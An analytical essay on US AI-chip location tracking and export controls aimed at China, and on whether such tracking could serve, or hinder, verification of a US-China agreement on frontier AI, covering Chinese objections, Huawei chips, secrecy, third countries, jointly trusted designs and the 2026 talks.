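The United States is developing most of today's chip tracking to keep chips away from China, the country that an agreement on frontier AI would most need to include. Some researchers see this work as a head start on verifying such an agreement, while Chinese officials and scholars mostly see it as surveillance by a rival. The same location check can support a treaty or enforce an embargo, depending largely on who runs it and how the result is used.

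### How tracking could help

An agreement would need tools and records that take years to build, and export enforcement is a way to fund that work now. If BIS starts testing chips abroad by the end of 2027, it should know by 2030 how often compliant chips fail the tests, how smugglers cheat and how well inspectors spot replicas. It could also have ownership records for millions of chips, which would be hard to reconstruct later because resellers close and lose their invoices.

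Tracking could also make a limit on AI more credible. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, dismissed a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Bessent was predicting what China would do, and Washington would have less need to guess if it could count China's chips.

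Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to a country if its rival complies, but costs the country 100 points if the rival cheats undetected. If *q* is the chance of undetected cheating, joining is worthwhile only when:

*10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q > 0*

That requires *q* to be below about 9%. The points are only an illustration, but a country with much more to lose than to gain will want to be very sure it could catch a cheat.

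A country could also use location reports to prove its restraint, much as O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to do. If China had no secret cluster, for example, a full count of its chips would convince other countries of that more effectively than a promise would.

### How it could hinder

An agreement has to satisfy both countries, though. A system that reports the location of China's chips to Washington lowers *q* for Washington but not for Beijing, so making it more accurate would give Beijing no more reason to sign.

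Export controls also reward the wrong behavior. If a smuggled chip truthfully answers a ping from Shanghai, its supplier may go to prison. Whoever holds the chip therefore has a reason to disconnect it, block the ping or extract the key. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would need the same chip to answer. By then, engineers in China might have spent years learning to defeat the system. (Their attacks could help designers fix flaws before a treaty depended on the system, but only if the designers found out about them.)

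The simplest way for a Chinese company to avoid American tracking is to buy chips that no American company made.

### What China has objected to

China objected to location tracking before any law required it. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, the chip Nvidia sold to China at the time. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting evidence. It also reports that some American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator also cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature.

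Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). It also denied that its chips had kill switches and argued against adding them. Transformer suggests that backdoors and tracking are the same problem for Nvidia, because both could make foreign customers trust it less. But that same month, the White House's AI Action Plan had called for the government to explore using location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern."

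The regulator's claim about tracking gained some support less than five months later, when Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence. The claim about remote shutdown has much less support, and checking a chip's location with a ping doesn't require the ability to shut it down. But some proposals for verifying a treaty involve chips that stop working automatically, and a Chinese official who read them could reasonably worry that location checks were only the first step.

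Reports emerged in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden trackers in chip shipments. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecom industry association, told China Daily that such behavior fuels Chinese companies' distrust of American ones.

China's objections in 2026 were broader. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that in July, after news that the Chip Security Act and two other bills would be added to the defense bill, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology. In November, the foreign ministry called the new rule on remote access "long-arm jurisdiction," meaning that one country applies its law inside others, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures,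 according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

These later statements are mainly about being refused chips and American law reaching into other countries. A more private way of checking locations would answer some of the regulator's 2025 complaints but do little about these two objections. Bessent offered no concession after Trump met Xi Jinping in November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says that the United States has curtailed remote access and that its technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

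China has also been reluctant to take the chips it can get, such as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips. Chinese officials have said little about individual purchases. Asked about H200s that a Chinese university had reportedly bought, a foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the case and repeated China's opposition to American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

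### Chips without American keys

Ping-based verification relies on public keys from the chip's designer. Huawei has no reason to supply its keys to a system built to enforce American export controls, so the system can't verify where its Ascend chips are.

Earlier estimates give a rough size for this gap. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China were a third of the country's AI compute, the total was about two million. Legal imports account for at least 460,000, which leaves up to 900,000 from other sources. Some of that may be older imports, but much of it is presumably Chinese-made. Smuggled chips wouldn't respond either, so a system based on American keys might cover less than a quarter of China's AI compute, even if Beijing let every legally imported chip respond. That 900,000 would be more than five times what a country would need to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations in six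 months.

According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. An agreement could provide for monitoring at TSMC, and a registry that started there would have recorded these chips, though possibly under the wrong owner. It would miss chips made in Chinese factories unless Beijing let inspectors in.

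Public evidence about Ascend production is thin, apart from estimates for single sites such as Horinger. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, who runs Huawei, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company admits that market shares are hard to establish. The claim is plausible, but outselling Nvidia is not a great achievement while both governments are restricting its sales. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at a conference in September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next Ascend chip by nine months but conceded that supply couldn't keep up.

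Huawei's Ascend chips have not replaced Nvidia's for the hardest work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites people working in Chinese AI who said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, including one who called them "less than H100." Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which they use through partners abroad.

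### Whether tracking speeds the shift to Huawei

Transformer reports the argument that compulsory tracking would drive foreign buyers away from American chips and make Huawei a better alternative. The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips* quotes Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, who said that Nvidia's chips were already "dispensable" for China. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect domestic chips to take over most of the Chinese market. But a forecast that Huawei will grow isn't evidence that tracking would cause that growth.

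The evidence points more to export controls. The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, whereas the Chip Security Act was first introduced in May 2025 and still isn't law. Chinese companies responded to the restrictions largely by looking for other ways to use American chips. Asia Times describes them importing Nvidia's chips through smugglers and shell companies and training models in Southeast Asia. Sellers in China could also ask three times as much for an H200 server in October 2026 as a year earlier, which suggests that buyers found the chips hard to replace.

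Huawei's chip shortage also limits the effect tracking could have. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, buyers who dislike tracking can't switch to it without taking chips from someone else. That would change if production caught up with demand.

The effect may be larger outside China, where buyers can choose either supplier more freely. Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence could be used to test whether tracking drives customers away. If it does, Huawei should gain more among neoclouds that have to run the software than among similar companies that don't. The comparison would be imperfect because the remote access rule is also affecting some of the same companies.

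### Why governments keep locations secret

A full list of chip locations would help a rival decide which buildings to bomb, because it would show how many chips each building held and expose small military sites that satellites miss. It would reveal little about where the largest data centers are, since they are easy to find from space. A ping is much too imprecise to guide a missile, but the operator of a landmark server could learn the chip's internet address from it, which might help a hacker.

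Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft American rule that the administration withdrew in March. It says anyone buying more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed American approval, and might have had to name the customers renting them and describe their models' architecture. Its example is Nscale, a British company that planned to provide Microsoft with 200,000 of these chips. A buyer might lose its customers' trust if it disclosed this information and get no chips if it refused.

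The Fudan article's main objection is about sovereignty. American officials could have claimed the right to enter foreign data centers, inspect the servers and read their logs. The article says this would turn a data center into an American "enclave" on another country's soil. It also criticizes "one-way transparency," since the buyer would have to reveal far more than the United States would.

That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the Chip Security Act, whose June version did not direct Commerce to check chips in the United States. But most countries admit nuclear inspectors from the IAEA, which suggests that some would accept inspections of their data centers if an international body carried them out and other countries faced the same rules.

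### What third countries stand to gain or lose

Singapore and Malaysia have more to gain from reliable tracking than China does. The November rule requires licenses for shipments to companies in both countries because of the risk that chips will be sent on to China. If a data center in Johor could show every day that its chips were still there, BIS would have less reason to examine each new purchase. But pings would not show who rents the chips, which is BIS's other concern.

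The November rule may also put local companies at a disadvantage. A company headquartered in the United States can avoid the new license requirement by reporting to BIS, but a Malaysian competitor may need a license. Both countries could also lose Chinese customers, who pay to train models on chips they can't import.

A country that cooperates with the United States can gain access to American chips, but it may have to make large concessions, as the United Arab Emirates did. According to the Fudan article, the Emirates accepted American security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025, Washington approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies, one in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia.

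An agreement between Washington and Beijing might give other countries clearer rules, but it could also require them to admit inspectors from both powers. These countries would have little say if the two negotiated alone.

### Designs that both sides could trust

American inspectors couldn't rely only on public keys supplied by Huawei, because the company could keep copies of the private keys and fake its chips' replies. This matters less for export controls, because Washington mainly suspects the chip's owner and can usually trust Nvidia not to help the owner cheat. Under a treaty, a manufacturer might help its own government cheat, so Chinese inspectors would have the same doubts about Nvidia.

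One remedy is a separate security device that both countries can examine. Ansari cites a recommendation to base such devices on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs that anyone can study. No one has built the tamper-proof processor that would use these designs to monitor an AI chip. Inspectors would also need to check that the factory had followed the design, which they could do by taking apart a random sample of finished devices. A sample of 300 would be enough to detect tampering with 1% of all the devices. It would cost about $9 million if each device were a whole AI chip, so small, cheap devices would be better.

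Harack and colleagues would use simple devices of this kind alongside their jointly built data center, but the scheme remains a proposal.

Another remedy is for a landmark to report only a region. It could confirm that a chip was within 600 km of Singapore, or outside China, without publishing the exact timing. This remedy is closest to existing technology, since the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software already use reply times. For a treaty, the answer "in China" would be enough to count a country's declared chips.

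A country could keep its chip locations secret and still allow inspections by submitting a sealed list. For each chip, it would calculate a hash of the serial number, the address and a secret random number, and hand over only the hash. When inspectors chose an entry, the country would reveal those details so that they could check them against the hash. This uses ordinary software, but it hides small sites much better than large ones. If inspectors opened 300 random entries, they would have a 95% chance of learning about a site with 1% of the country's chips, but only a 26% chance for a site with 0.1%.

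A neutral body could hold the list and run the landmarks, but no such body exists for AI chips. The Center for American Progress describes Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization as an answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Neither seems neutral enough for the other side to accept. Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

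The two governments could avoid needing a neutral operator by each putting a landmark server in the same building, for example in Singapore. A chip would have to answer both servers, so neither government would have to rely on the other's timing measurements.

Applying the same chip-tracking rules to the United States and China would require no new technology. Before the September talks, China's state television said that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it should first prove that they were "equally effective against its own companies." The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already mostly meets this condition, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. That may be so for rules on AI developers, but not for chip tracking. To disclose as much as it wants to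 know about China, Washington would have to declare clusters such as Colossus 2. The United States would have to reveal more than China under the same rule because American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin official talks on AI, ending a two-year break, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China had objected strongly to American controls on AI chips in an earlier round, Geopolitechs reports in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States kept those controls off the agenda when officials met in New York in September.

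At the New York talks, the United States and China discussed telling each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important, but he presented the idea as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. A few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence."

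Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Counting chips couldn't verify that promise, because a chip can do the same calculation whether or not an officer approves the result.

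None of the commitments announced so far would make either country count its chips or let the other check them. Sharing test methods could still be useful practice, since the two sides would have to agree on how to measure something. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access and verification could easily disrupt the talks.

Unofficial meetings have come a little closer to the subject of chip tracking. Former officials and experts from the United States and China discussed semiconductors in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Participants can't commit their governments, but they can try out ideas that officials aren't ready to propose.

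Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said farm trade was an easier subject for the two sides than AI and chip controls, and that they might want to start with something easy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
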